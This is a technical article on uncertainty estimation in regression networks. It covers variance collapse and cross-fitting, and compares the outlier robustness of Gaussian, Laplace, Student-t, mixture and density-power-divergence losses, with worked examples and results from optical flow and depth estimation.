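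The experiments covered thirteen prediction targets: ten molecular properties, people's ages in the UTKFace photographs, and the targets of two tabular data sets. The network that predicted age was trained on 19,284 images, with another 2,410 held out. The table gives its average test NLL before and after multiplying all the predicted variances by a single factor chosen on the held-out images.

| Training method | NLL before | NLL after |
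|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLL | 27.4 | 3.37 |
| Beta-NLL | 12.1 | 3.32 |
| Faithful loss | 104 | 3.60 |
| Held-out variance heads | not needed | 3.25 |

We can estimate from these numbers roughly how far the variances had collapsed. If the variances are too small by a factor of k on average, correcting them lowers the mean NLL by (k − 1 − log k)/2. The drop of 24 for the ordinary NLL implies a k of about 53, so the predicted standard deviations were about seven times too small. They were nearly five times too small for beta-NLL and about fourteen times for the faithful loss. These figures are rough because the three training runs behind each average differed a lot.

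The single factor produced nearly all of the improvement on this task, and the new heads added little. They helped more on some molecular properties. For one energy, the NLL was −3.46 with the new heads and −2.98 with the best of the rescaled alternatives. For another energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough for the new method to beat networks that had learned the variance during training. Beta-NLL with a correction factor did better on California house prices, 0.434 against 0.519.

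The variances do not always collapse. On a data set of song release years, with about 371,000 training examples, the correction factor lowered the ordinary NLL only from 3.43 to 3.38. Where variances did collapse, they were often still larger for harder examples, so a ranking measure such as AUSE would not have revealed the problem.

Fitting the variance on held-out data prevents the collapse, but outliers in that data inflate the estimate again. If the held-out labels are as contaminated as the sample in the previous section, a variance head fitted to them outputs a standard deviation of 3.3 or more where the inlier noise is 1. A correction factor fitted to the same labels is also inflated. Estimating the inlier noise requires either clean held-out labels or a robust fitting method.

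### Using the same labels twice

A network can be overconfident even if it doesn't fit its labels exactly. Suppose two labels for the same input have independent noise of variance 1, and the model predicts their average. Each label pulls the average towards itself, so its expected squared residual is only 0.5. For a new label, the expected squared residual is 1.5, which is 1 from the label's own noise plus 0.5 from the prediction's error. A variance fitted to the two training residuals is therefore, on average, a third of what it should be for new labels.

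The expected squared error on a new label exceeds that on the training label by twice the covariance between the training label and the prediction. For ordinary linear regression with p coefficients and n labels, the expected squared error is 1 − p/n times the noise variance on the training labels and 1 + p/n times the noise variance on new ones. With 100 coefficients and 1,000 labels, the predicted standard deviation is about 10% too small. Neural networks have no such simple formula, but the covariance tends to grow as training continues and the fit becomes closer.

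Cross-fitting removes this covariance without permanently setting any data aside. It divides the training set into, say, ten folds and trains ten networks, each on a different set of nine. Each network predicts the labels in the fold it did not train on, which gives every label an out-of-fold residual. The variance model learns from these residuals. Their expected square is the noise variance plus the squared error of the network's prediction, so the method estimates the total error.

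The best test of this idea comes from outside perception. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) trains networks to infer a simulation's hidden inputs from its output. When the networks output Gaussians, the standard training method is the same as for a variance head. One test problem had 200 hidden inputs and 10,000 training simulations. The table shows the average squared error divided by the predicted variance, which should be 1. Higher values indicate overconfidence.

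| Training method | Squared error / predicted variance |
|---|---|
| Standard NLL | 1.095 |
| Beta-NLL, with β = 1 | 1.082 |
| Stopped gradients, similar to the faithful loss | 1.090 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 |
| The same two stages, with residuals from labels already seen | 1.150 |

Beta-NLL and stopped gradients barely changed the overconfidence, because they alter how the network learns the value but still fit the variance to labels it has already used. The last row is the most informative because that variant predicted the values exactly as accurately as cross-fitting did and differed only in the source of the residuals.

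The overconfidence is small here, with standard deviations about 5% too low. The networks had already been carefully tuned and trained with early stopping, which ends training when the likelihood on a validation set stops improving. In one run reported by Regier, the predicted values improved until epoch 337, while the error estimates became steadily more overconfident from the start. The validation likelihood was best at epoch 278, so early stopping left the values less accurate than they could have been and the error estimates still somewhat overconfident. Multiplying the standard deviations by one factor corrected the ratio to 1.002 but recovered very little of the likelihood that cross-fitting gained, because the predicted values were still less accurate.

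The effect was larger on some other problems and smaller on others. The ratio for standard training was 1.5 on a problem where the noise level varies enormously, 1.2 when reconstructing galaxies from images distorted by gravity, and 1.007 on a problem with 20 hidden quantities, where there was practically nothing to correct. Cross-fitting also takes longer. The galaxy task took about an hour instead of less than ten minutes because cross-fitting required ten networks for the value.

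It isn't clear how much of this applies to perception. The overconfidence doesn't arise if every training step uses fresh simulations, but a depth network is usually trained on the same images many times, as these networks were. It also has far more labels, although neighbouring pixels are so similar that their labels add much less information than independent ones would. A single held-out set is probably more practical for a large vision model.

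### Thin tails

Even a correct variance can lead to badly wrong probabilities. Under a Gaussian, the probability of an error larger than six standard deviations, in either direction, is about 2 in a billion.

If the contamination in the running example falls to 1%, 99% of the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest are at +10 or −10. The variance of all the errors is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and every outlier lies 7.1 standard deviations from the prediction. Under a Gaussian with the correct standard deviation, an error beyond six standard deviations would occur about once in 1,650 depth images of 640 by 480 pixels. There would actually be about 3,000 such errors in every image, about five million times as many.

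The average NLL doesn't reveal this, because for a Gaussian prediction with the correct variance it is ½ log v + ½ plus a constant, whatever the shape of the actual error distribution. The ratio of squared error to predicted variance also averages exactly 1. Coverage reveals the problem only when measured at several levels. The middle column of the next table follows from the example. The right-hand column comes from *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, which also tested a Gaussian with one constant variance for each of its thirteen targets, fitted on held-out data.

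| Nominal coverage | Coverage with 1% outliers | Average coverage on thirteen real targets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92.0% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 89.0% |
| 95% | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 92.5% |

In both columns, coverage starts above the nominal level but loses that margin as the level rises. In the example, a 99.9% interval would still cover only 99.0%, because no interval of a plausible width includes the outliers. The real data had no planted outliers, but easy and hard inputs shared one variance, which is enough to produce more very large errors than a Gaussian would.

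Widening the Gaussian doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation would have to be 3.9 to give errors of 10 or more their true probability of 1%. The interval that should contain half of the errors would then contain 98% of them.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

A contaminated model is underconfident on ordinary inputs and overconfident on rare ones when it gives both the same variance, one between their mean squared errors. Consider a depth network that fails to recognise occlusion edges. Its errors are typically 10 cm on ordinary pixels and a metre at edges, which make up 10% of the image. If the variance head has learned the average squared error correctly, it predicts a standard deviation of 33 cm everywhere. This is more than three times too large on ordinary pixels and three times too small at the edges.

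If edges make up only 1% of the pixels, the predicted standard deviation is 14 cm, which fits ordinary pixels quite well, but the errors at the edges are now seven standard deviations. As difficult inputs become rarer, the estimate improves for most of the data but gets worse for the difficult inputs, where it matters most.

Overfitting can remove the underconfidence without improving the estimates for rare inputs. If the network with 10% edge pixels also shrinks its standard deviations sevenfold, as the age network apparently did, it predicts one of about 5 cm everywhere. That makes it overconfident by a factor of two on ordinary pixels and about 21 at the edges.

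## Which heavier-tailed distributions resist outliers, and how far?

A Gaussian gives large errors so little probability that a few wrong labels can make its fitted variance several times larger. A heavier-tailed distribution, whose density falls more slowly away from the centre, can fit a large residual without widening as much. Switching to one only requires changing the formula for the training loss. But protecting the predicted value from outliers is much easier than protecting the predicted scale, and the most popular replacement, the Laplace distribution, protects only the value.

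### Laplace noise protects the value but not the scale

With b for the scale, the Laplace NLL of one label and its derivatives are

$$L = \frac{|r|}{b} + \log 2b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{\operatorname{sign}(r)}{b}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{b-|r|}{b^2}.$$

Every label pulls on the value with the same strength, 1/b, however large its residual. If all the labels share one value and one scale, the pulls balance when half the labels lie above the value and half below, so the fitted value is the median, which has a breakdown point of 50%. In the contaminated sample from earlier, where 10% of the labels are outliers, moving the outliers to +10 shifts the median by 0.14, and moving them to +100 has no further effect. The mean shifts by 1.0 when the outliers are at +10 and by 10 when they are at +100.

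The fitted scale is the average of the absolute residuals. It resists outliers better than an average of squares, but one label can still move it without limit, so its influence function is unbounded and its breakdown point is zero. The scale is 0.80 on clean standard normal data, 1.72 with the outliers at ±10 (about 2.2 times the clean value), and 10.7 with the outliers at ±100 (about 13 times). A network trained with this loss can therefore predict good depths but badly inflated error bars from the same labels.

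The Laplace loss for an outlier is lowest when the scale b equals the absolute residual. With a residual of 10, the loss is 10.7 at b = 1, 4.0 at b = 10 and 5.4 at b = 100. Beyond the minimum, the log term grows faster than the residual term shrinks. A wrong scale increases the loss less than it does under a Gaussian. Halving the best scale adds 0.31 and doubling it adds 0.19, compared with 0.81 and 0.32 for the Gaussian standard deviation.

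The advantage over the Gaussian also depends on labels sharing a scale. If the network could give each label its own scale, b would settle at |r| and the loss would become log |r| plus a constant, as it would under a Gaussian or Student-t distribution. So the choice of distribution matters for wrong labels that the network can't recognise as wrong from the image, which is where Gaussian attenuation fails. A heavier-tailed distribution doesn't prevent the collapse that occurs when a large network memorises its labels.

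### Student-t noise can protect both

The Student-t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom ν, which sets the weight of the tails. At ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and as ν grows it approaches a Gaussian. Its NLL is

$$L = \log\sigma + \frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\sigma^2}\right) + \text{a constant that depends on } \nu .$$

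Here σ is a scale and not a standard deviation. With z = r/σ for the standardised residual, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\,w\,\frac{r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log\sigma} = 1 - w z^2, \qquad w = \frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}.$$

The formulas match the Gaussian ones except for the weight w. The fitted value is a weighted average of the labels, and the fitted σ² is the average of the squared residuals, each multiplied by its w. For ν = 3, a label σ away from the fitted value has a weight of 1, and a label 10σ away has a weight of 0.04. The farther label's pull on the fitted value is 0.39, compared with 1 for the nearer label, and the pull keeps falling with distance. Unlike attenuation by a predicted variance, this weight depends on the label itself, so it can reduce the effect of a wrong label even when the network cannot distinguish its input from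 those with good labels.

For the scale, the useful comparison is the upward pull on its logarithm, which doesn't depend on the units.

| Residual divided by scale | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 99 | 9 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 9,999 | 99 | 3.00 |

The Student-t pull never exceeds ν. This gives the breakdown point in a few lines. Suppose a fraction η of the labels are outliers, extremely far away, and the scale has already grown very large. The good labels now lie close to the centre compared with the scale, and each pulls the logarithm down with a strength of almost 1, the most that any label can exert. Each outlier pulls it up with a strength of at most ν. The scale stops growing as long as ην is less than 1 − η, so the breakdown point is

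$$\eta^{*} = \frac{1}{\nu+1} \qquad \text{for } \nu \ge 1 .$$

That is 50% for the Cauchy distribution, 25% for ν = 3 and zero in the Gaussian limit. (Below ν = 1 a different failure comes first, in which many identical labels shrink the scale to zero.)

With ν = 3 and 10% of the labels arbitrarily far away, the estimated scale is 1.39 times its value on clean data. The protection weakens well before the breakdown point of 25%, where the scale can grow without limit. The scale is about 2.7 times its clean value at 20% contamination and about 6 times at 24%.

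The next table gives the fits to the contaminated sample. In the value columns, all the outliers are on one side. In the scale columns, they are split evenly between the two sides, and each scale is compared with the scale from the same distribution's fit to clean data.

| Assumed noise | Shift in value, outliers at +10 | Shift in value, outliers at +100 | Growth in scale, outliers at ±10 | Growth in scale, outliers at ±100 |
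|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 | 10 | 3.3× | 32× |
| Laplace | 0.14 | 0.14 | 2.2× | 13× |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 1.2× | 1.2× |

The Cauchy distribution looks best for resisting outliers, but its estimates are less precise when the labels are clean. Lucas measured this loss in *Robustness Properties of the Student t Based Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, using 400 simulated samples of 25 Gaussian observations each. The standard deviation of the estimates across samples was 0.205 for the mean, 0.213 for a Student-t fit with ν = 5, 0.248 for the median and 0.259 for the Cauchy fit. To match the precision of the mean, the ν = 5 fit therefore needs roughly 8% more data and the Cauchy fit roughly 60% more.

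### More dimensions and unusual inputs

A network can predict several coordinates jointly, with a full covariance matrix instead of a single scale. For a Student-t distribution in q dimensions, the weight becomes (ν + q)/(ν + s), where s is the squared residual measured against that matrix. Dümbgen and Tyler, in *On the Breakdown Properties of Some Multivariate M-Functionals*, prove that the breakdown point is 1/(q + ν) if the clean data don't concentrate on a line or plane. With ν = 3, that is 1/6 for a 3D point and 1/10 for a box with seven parameters. Fitting each coordinate separately would keep the breakdown point at 1/4, but the network would no longer model the correlations between coordinates.

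Dümbgen and Tyler also show that only outliers concentrated near a line, plane or other low-dimensional subspace can cause breakdown at this fraction. This worst case is realistic in perception, where errors often have a preferred direction. For instance, a wrong depth moves a 3D point along the camera's line of sight.

All these breakdown points concern a single value and scale, or a single vector and matrix, fitted to many labels. Regression also has the problem of leverage: an example with an unusual input strongly affects the prediction near that input because few other examples constrain it. *Breakdown points of t-type regression estimators* (2000) addresses this for linear regression. The usual estimators designed to limit leverage have a breakdown point below one divided by the number of dimensions. Weighting the residuals properly before applying a Student-t likelihood removes this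 dependence on dimension, and the Cauchy version reaches 50%. The weights depend on where each input lies among the others, which is much harder to define for images passing through a network that learns its own features than for a few columns of numbers. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to a depth network.

### Should the data choose the degrees of freedom?

Lucas shows that estimating ν along with the value and scale removes part of the protection against outliers. The derivative of the loss with respect to ν contains log(1 + z²/ν), which has no upper limit, so the influence function of ν is unbounded. The influence function of the scale is also unbounded, because the estimates of ν and the scale depend on each other. If ν is fixed in advance, the influence on the value and scale is bounded.

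A distant outlier lowers the estimate of ν because heavier tails make the outlier more probable. It also lowers the estimate of the scale because, once the tails account for the outlier, the centre of the distribution can fit the good labels more tightly.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, an outlier has to be extremely far away to distort the fit much. With outliers at ±10, the best fit to the contaminated sample has a ν of about 1.3 and a scale of about 0.81. Moving the outliers to ±100 lowers ν to about 0.8 and the scale to about 0.66. On clean Gaussian data, the best fit would have infinite ν and a scale of 1.

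Lucas found the same pattern in simulations. In one simulation, 90% of draws came from one Gaussian and 10% from another nine times as wide, and the median estimate of ν was 1.7. The estimated value was still as accurate as with any fixed ν in the experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.079, compared with 0.081 for ν = 5 and 0.206 for the ordinary mean. On purely Gaussian samples, at least half of the estimates of ν reached the search's upper limit of 695. Lucas concludes that estimating ν is harmless or even helpful for the value, but that the estimate should not be interpreted as the true degrees of freedom.

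The proof that outliers have a bounded influence on the estimated value assumes symmetric errors. Sensor holes stored as zero depth violate this assumption because they all err in the same direction. With asymmetric errors, the estimated value generally depends on the estimates of ν and the scale, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Whether a low estimate of ν is a fault depends on the purpose of the error estimate. Fixing ν is suitable for estimating inlier noise, but if the process that produces the outliers will continue in use, estimating ν gives a better description of the total error. In the contaminated sample, 10% of the errors have a size of 10 or more. The fitted Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t with ν = 3 all give such errors a probability between 0.2% and 0.3%. Estimating ν raises the probability to about 2.6%, which is still too low. In the door frame example, 5% of correct labels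 differ from the prediction by 30 standard deviations, but under a fit with ν = 3, an error that large would occur about once in 16,000 pixels. The heavy tails limit the corridor wall's influence on the fit, but the fitted distribution still greatly understates how often such errors occur.

Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, has the network output a location, a scale and ν for each input. Because ν can vary with the input, a depth network could predict heavy tails at object edges and nearly Gaussian noise on flat walls.

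A low predicted ν fits best where the network can't tell inputs with small errors from inputs with large ones. If the network could recognise one particular image and predict its typical error size exactly, the best scale would equal that error. At that scale, a Gaussian gives the label a higher density than any Student-t does (0.242/|r|, against 0.159/|r| for the Cauchy), so a wide Gaussian, and therefore a high ν, best fits a large error that the network can predict.

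Wrong labels that a network cannot distinguish from correct ones produce such a mixture, so they lower ν on good inputs as well. ν is also hard to estimate because it depends on rare labels in the tails. In Lucas's samples of 25 observations from a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, the median estimate was 3.8 but the average was 169, because some samples were practically indistinguishable from Gaussian ones. A network usually has only one label per image location, so it has to learn ν from inputs it treats as similar. Fixing ν between 3 and 5 is safer unless clean validation data show that the predicted tails are accurate.

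### A loss with an adjustable shape

Barron's adaptive loss covers a range of familiar losses with one formula. With c for the scale and α for the shape, it is

$$\rho(r) = \frac{|\alpha-2|}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{(r/c)^2}{|\alpha-2|}+1\right)^{\alpha/2}-1\right].$$

This loss is half the squared error in the limit α = 2, a smooth version of the absolute error at α = 1, and log(1 + r²/(2c²)) in the limit α = 0. A residual of 10c gives a loss of 50, 9.0 and 3.9 at these three settings. At α = −2 it gives a loss of 1.9, and no residual gives a loss above 2.

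Dividing exp(−ρ) by its total area turns the loss ρ into a probability density. This requires a finite area, which holds only when α ≥ 0. When α is negative, the loss levels off at 1 + 2/|α|, so exp(−ρ) never falls below a positive constant and its area is infinite.

This matters if training is supposed to learn the shape. Lowering α reduces ρ for every non-zero residual, so minimising ρ alone would push α as low as the program allows, whatever the data. Adding the logarithm of the area to the loss counteracts this. With c fixed, moving from α = 2 to α = 0 adds 0.57 to the loss of every label, so the total loss falls only if there are enough large residuals. When α is negative, the area is infinite, so the loss provides no prediction intervals, though it can still serve as a fixed loss for training the value.

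Protecting the scale from outliers requires a heavier tail than protecting the value. For large residuals, the pull on the value grows as |r| to the power α − 1, so it stays bounded when α is at most 1. The pull on the logarithm of the scale c grows as |r| to the power α, which is unbounded for any positive α. Among the proper densities, only α = 0, the Cauchy distribution, protects the scale. With α = 0.5, for example, the pull on the value is bounded, but a single label can still inflate the scale without limit.

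### Mixtures with a component for outliers

A more direct approach describes the outliers as a separate group. The simplest such model adds a uniform density u to the Gaussian N:

$$p(r) = (1-\pi)\,N(r;\,0,\sigma^2) + \pi u .$$

The deep regression method DeepGUM takes its name from this Gaussian-uniform mixture. Each label's weight in the Gaussian fit is the probability, under the current model, that it came from the Gaussian:

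$$w = \frac{(1-\pi)\,N(r;\,0,\sigma^2)}{(1-\pi)\,N(r;\,0,\sigma^2)+\pi u}.$$

The weight is nearly 1 close to the centre and falls to almost zero far away. On the contaminated sample with outliers at ±10 and a uniform density over that range, the fitted σ is about 0.94 and the fitted π about 14%. The scale is slightly too small because the fit also assigns some good labels in the Gaussian's tails to the uniform component. With outliers at ±100, it assigns fewer good labels to that component, and σ is about 0.99. This is the most accurate estimate of the inlier noise so far, and the fit also estimates the contamination rate.

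The uniform component needs a range, which is commonly set to the range of the data. One very distant label then stretches the range and reduces u for all the others. *Breakdown Points for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Location-Scale Mixtures* (Hennig, 2004) studies the effect of such outliers when a model fits two or more clusters. If the number of clusters is fixed, one cluster can end up fitting a single extreme point, leaving the remaining clusters to cover all the good data. Neither Student-t clusters nor an added uniform component prevents this.

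Such a guarantee concerns the worst case, and the methods differ enormously in how far away an outlier must be to capture a cluster. Hennig added one outlier to 50 points in two clusters centred on 0 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows roughly where the outlier had to lie to do this. The exact positions depend on the smallest scale the method allows, here 0.025.

| Mixture | Position of the outlier at breakdown |
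|---|---|
| Gaussian | 15 |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 800 |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 3.8 million |
| Gaussian with a uniform component | 35 million |

The theoretical weakness of the last method rarely matters, because no depth camera returns a reading of 35 million metres. Hennig's remedy is to fix the uniform density in advance so that no label can change it. With this change, three outliers at 50 destroyed a cluster in the same data, but two did not. Perception systems can often fix the density easily, because the sensor's maximum range or the image width gives a natural limit.

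His results are most relevant to networks that predict several candidate values for one input, each with its own scale, because one candidate can end up fitting a wrong label. A mixture whose components all share a centre avoids this particular failure.

### Two choices in optical flow

In *SEA-RAFT*, Wang, Lipson and Deng (2024) train an optical flow network using a mixture distribution whose components share a centre. The problem they address is that some pixels have correct labels that no network could predict. In the ten examples with the highest errors in the training and validation sets of FlyingChairs, a synthetic dataset, they found that ambiguous cases, such as heavy occlusion, dominated the error. These pixels could dominate training under the usual absolute-error loss.

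A plain Laplace loss with a scale for each pixel should reduce their weight, but it made the network less accurate. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The log term makes training numerically unstable, which they address by predicting the logarithm of the scale. The loss also differs from the benchmark's measure of success, the endpoint error, which is the distance between the predicted and true motion vectors and takes no account of uncertainty. Their solution is a mixture of two Laplace distributions for each component of the motion:

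$$p(r) = \alpha\,\frac{e^{-|r|}}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e^{-|r|/b}}{2b}, \qquad b \ge 1 .$$

Here α is a mixing proportion, unrelated to the shape α above. The network predicts α, b and the motion vector, but the first component has a fixed scale of one pixel. When α is close to 1, the loss is the absolute error plus a constant, so ordinary pixels train as they would without uncertainty estimation. The second component accounts for ambiguous pixels.

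If α is 0.9 and b is 10, a residual of 1 pixel pulls on the predicted motion with a strength of 0.98, and one of 10 pixels with a strength of 0.11. When the two pixels look identical to the network, a single Laplace distribution would give both residuals the same pull, but the mixture still reduces the pull of the larger one.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on two held-out sequences from Spring, a dataset of animated scenes.

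| Loss | Endpoint error, in pixels |
|---|---|
| Mixture of Laplace, one scale fixed | 0.187 |
| Absolute error | 0.206 |
| Mixture of Gaussians, one scale fixed | 0.210 |
| Single Laplace | 0.217 |
| Mixture of Laplace, both scales free | 0.248 |

Fixing one of the two scales matters more than using a mixture. When both were learned, the best loss became the worst, 20% worse than the absolute error. The network can then shrink one scale on easy pixels and so give them more weight, much as the Gaussian NLL did on the sine wave, but the comparison doesn't establish that this was the cause. The test also covered only two sequences, so the gap between the middle three losses may not mean much.

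The comparison measures only accuracy. The mixture's predicted error distribution must be several times too wide on ordinary pixels, because neither scale can fall below one pixel. The narrowest distribution the network can predict therefore has a mean absolute error of one pixel along each axis, whereas the actual average endpoint error was about a fifth of a pixel. The fixed scale helps the network learn motion, but anyone who needs calibrated errors would have to correct the distribution afterwards.

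A plain Laplace loss can still work in a strong model. In *FAST*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it to train a large optical flow network with one scale for each pixel. The network predicts the inverse of the scale, which they call confidence. They choose this loss because it stops ambiguous regions and noisy labels from dominating training, but they warn that the network may assign low confidence to difficult pixels that it could learn to match.

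They therefore add a second loss that ignores the predicted confidence, so that difficult pixels keep some influence on the predicted motion even when their confidence is low. This loss applies to pixels visible in both images. It is the adaptive loss with a fixed shape of 0.5, so an error ten times as large produces a gradient about a third as large. It doesn't make the scale robust to outliers, because the scale still comes from the Laplace NLL and follows the average absolute error.

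On Spring's test set, the largest version of the newer network had an endpoint error of 0.323 pixels, and SEA-RAFT had 0.363. The newer network started from a much larger pretrained model and trained on six million image pairs, so we can't tell from these results which loss is better. They show that a network can predict a per-pixel Laplace scale and still be highly accurate, at least when a second loss limits the side effects.

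### Intervals from the fitted distribution

The assumed noise distribution also determines how to convert a predicted scale into an interval. Many programs report the prediction plus or minus two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of a Gaussian. Plus or minus two scale parameters covers much less of a Laplace or Student-t distribution. The correct 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the predicted distribution.

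For a Laplace distribution with nominal coverage 1 − a, the interval is

$$\mu \pm b\,\log\frac{1}{a}.$$

A 95% interval therefore extends about 3.0 times the scale on each side. For a Student-t distribution, the multiplier depends on ν and can be read from t tables.

| Distribution | Half-width for 50%, in scales | For 95% | For 99.9% | Coverage of ±2 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.67 | 1.96 | 3.29 | 95.4% |
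| Laplace | 0.69 | 3.00 | 6.91 | 86.5% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 0.76 | 3.18 | 12.9 | 86.1% |
| Student-t, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 12.7 | 637 | 70.5% |

Converting the scale to a standard deviation first helps only partly. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale for a Laplace distribution and √3 times the scale for a Student-t with ν = 3, and an interval of ±2 standard deviations covers 94% and 96% respectively. But a 99.9% interval needs ±4.9 standard deviations for the Laplace and ±7.5 for the Student-t, compared with ±3.3 for a Gaussian. When ν is at or below 2, the Student-t has no finite standard deviation, so the method fails. This is a real possibility when a network predicts ν, since the estimate from the contaminated sample was 1.3.

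For the same reason, a smaller scale doesn't imply a narrower interval. On that sample, a fixed ν of 3 gives a scale of 1.09 and a 95% interval of ±3.5. Estimating ν reduces the scale to 0.81 but widens the interval to about ±6.0, almost as wide as the Gaussian's ±6.5. A user who compared only the scales would think the model with the estimated ν was more certain.

Pourkamali-Anaraki reports that networks with Student-t outputs produce narrower intervals than those with Gaussian outputs while maintaining proper coverage. This can happen in the contaminated sample, where the 90% interval is ±5.4 from the Gaussian fit and ±2.6 from the Student-t fit with ν = 3. The intervals contain 90% and 89% of the labels, respectively, because both include nearly all the good labels and neither reaches the outliers. The advantage disappears at higher coverage levels, because any interval that covers 95%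 of this sample must extend to ±10.

A mixture has no single multiplier. For the flow mixture with α = 0.9 and scales of 1 and 10 pixels, the 95% interval comes from solving

$$0.9\,e^{-t} + 0.1\,e^{-t/10} = 0.05 ,$$

which gives a half-width t of about 7.1 pixels. Using only the narrow component would give 3.0 pixels, and two standard deviations of the whole mixture would give 9.3. A computer can solve the equation for every pixel in a few steps, so there is little reason to use either shortcut.

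## Can the training loss be made robust without changing the assumed noise?

A network can keep its Gaussian output and still resist wrong labels if training replaces the negative log-likelihood with a loss that limits the effect of any one label. The density power divergence gives almost no weight to labels far from the prediction, and the energy score measures errors as distances instead of log-densities. Both losses protect the predicted standard deviation as well as the predicted value. However, they work because a single Gaussian can't describe the outliers, so the protection largely disappears when the network can fit a separate distribution to them.

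### Density power divergence

Let g be the distribution that the labels come from and f the distribution that the network predicts. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far f is from g:

$$\text{KL}(g,f) = \int g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy .$$

Only the term −∫ g log f depends on the network, and averaging −log f(y) over the training labels to estimate it gives the NLL. Since −log f(y) grows without limit as f(y) approaches zero, one label to which the model assigns a density near zero can add more to the loss than all the others combined.

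The density power divergence replaces the logarithm with a power λ > 0:

$$d_\lambda(g,f) = \int \left[ f^{1+\lambda} - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) f^{\lambda} g + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\, g^{1+\lambda} \right] dy .$$

It becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence as λ approaches zero, and the integrated squared difference between the two densities at λ = 1. The last term doesn't depend on the network. For a Gaussian, the rest gives the following loss for one label:

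$$L_\lambda = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-\lambda/2}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}} - \frac{1+\lambda}{\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda r^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right].$$

The derivative of f^λ is λf^λ times the derivative of log f. Each label therefore contributes its ordinary likelihood gradient multiplied by a power of its own predicted density. When all labels share one σ, this amounts to a weight of

$$w = e^{-\lambda r^2/(2\sigma^2)} .$$

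A label 4σ from the prediction has a weight of 0.45 at λ = 0.1 and 0.018 at λ = 0.5. At 10σ, the weights are 0.007 and about 10⁻¹¹, respectively. The pull on the predicted value is proportional to wr, so it grows until the residual reaches σ/√λ (3.2σ at λ = 0.1 and 1.4σ at λ = 0.5), then falls towards zero.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives, for n labels,

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum w\,r^2}{\sum w - n\lambda/(1+\lambda)^{3/2}} .$$

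The subtraction in the denominator corrects for good labels in the tails also losing weight. Without it, the estimate would be too small on clean data.

On the contaminated sample from earlier, with 10% of the labels far from the rest, λ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 1.04. The outliers have almost no weight, but they still count towards n, so the correction is slightly too large. The Gaussian NLL gives 3.3 with the outliers at ±10, and a Student-t fit with ν = 3 inflates its scale by a factor of 1.4.

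A small λ can fail when the outliers are close. At λ = 0.1, the estimated standard deviation is 1.01 with outliers at ±100, but with outliers at ±10 the loss is lowest near a standard deviation of 2.5. At that width, the outliers are four standard deviations away and keep almost half their weight. The loss has another, slightly higher minimum near a standard deviation of 1.15, so training could settle at either.

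### The method rRNet

Ghosh and Jana apply this loss to regression networks in a method they call rRNet, which alternates between two steps. It trains the network for 100 passes through the data with σ fixed, using a standard optimiser, and then solves for the best σ with the network fixed. The starting σ is a multiple of the median absolute deviation of the untrained network's residuals. Ghosh and Jana prove that, under conditions on the two steps, the procedure converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the global minimum.

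They also prove that a wrong label has a bounded influence on the predicted values and on σ for every λ above zero, even in networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink. The breakdown point is 50% for every λ between 0 and 1 if the good data follow the assumed noise distribution, whereas it is zero for Gaussian maximum likelihood.

The 50% figure describes outliers that move off to infinity. The calculation with λ = 0.1 shows how much nearby outliers can inflate σ at a contamination rate of 10%. The proof also assumes that the outliers have a probability density, which excludes wrong labels that are all exactly equal, such as sensor holes stored as 0 m. Suppose 40% of the labels for a wall are holes, and the model has one depth and one σ for the whole wall. At λ = 0.5, a narrow Gaussian at 0 m then has a lower loss than any Gaussian around the true depth. As σ shrinks, the loss at 0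 m falls to minus infinity whenever the share of identical labels exceeds λ/(1 + λ)^{3/2}, which is 27% here. The implementation keeps σ above 0.001, which stops the loss from diverging but doesn't bring the fit back to the wall.

Ghosh and Jana simulated seven functions, with 1,000 data sets for each, and replaced up to 30% of the observations with outliers. One function was a curve that oscillates faster towards one end. It had 800 points and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors of the outliers averaged +2. Another was a smooth surface, where they replaced the inputs as well as the labels, so the outliers had high leverage. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data. Noise alone accounts for 0.01 of this error on the curve and 0.0025 on the surface.

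| Training loss | Curve, no outliers | Curve, 10% | Curve, 30% | Surface, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.4102 | 0.2300 |
| Density power, λ = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.3148 | 0.0913 |
| Density power, λ = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0140 | 0.0080 |
| Density power, λ = 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0140 | 0.0145 | 0.0098 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0256 | 0.2201 |
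| Tukey's loss | 0.0132 | 0.0130 | 0.0181 | 0.0126 |

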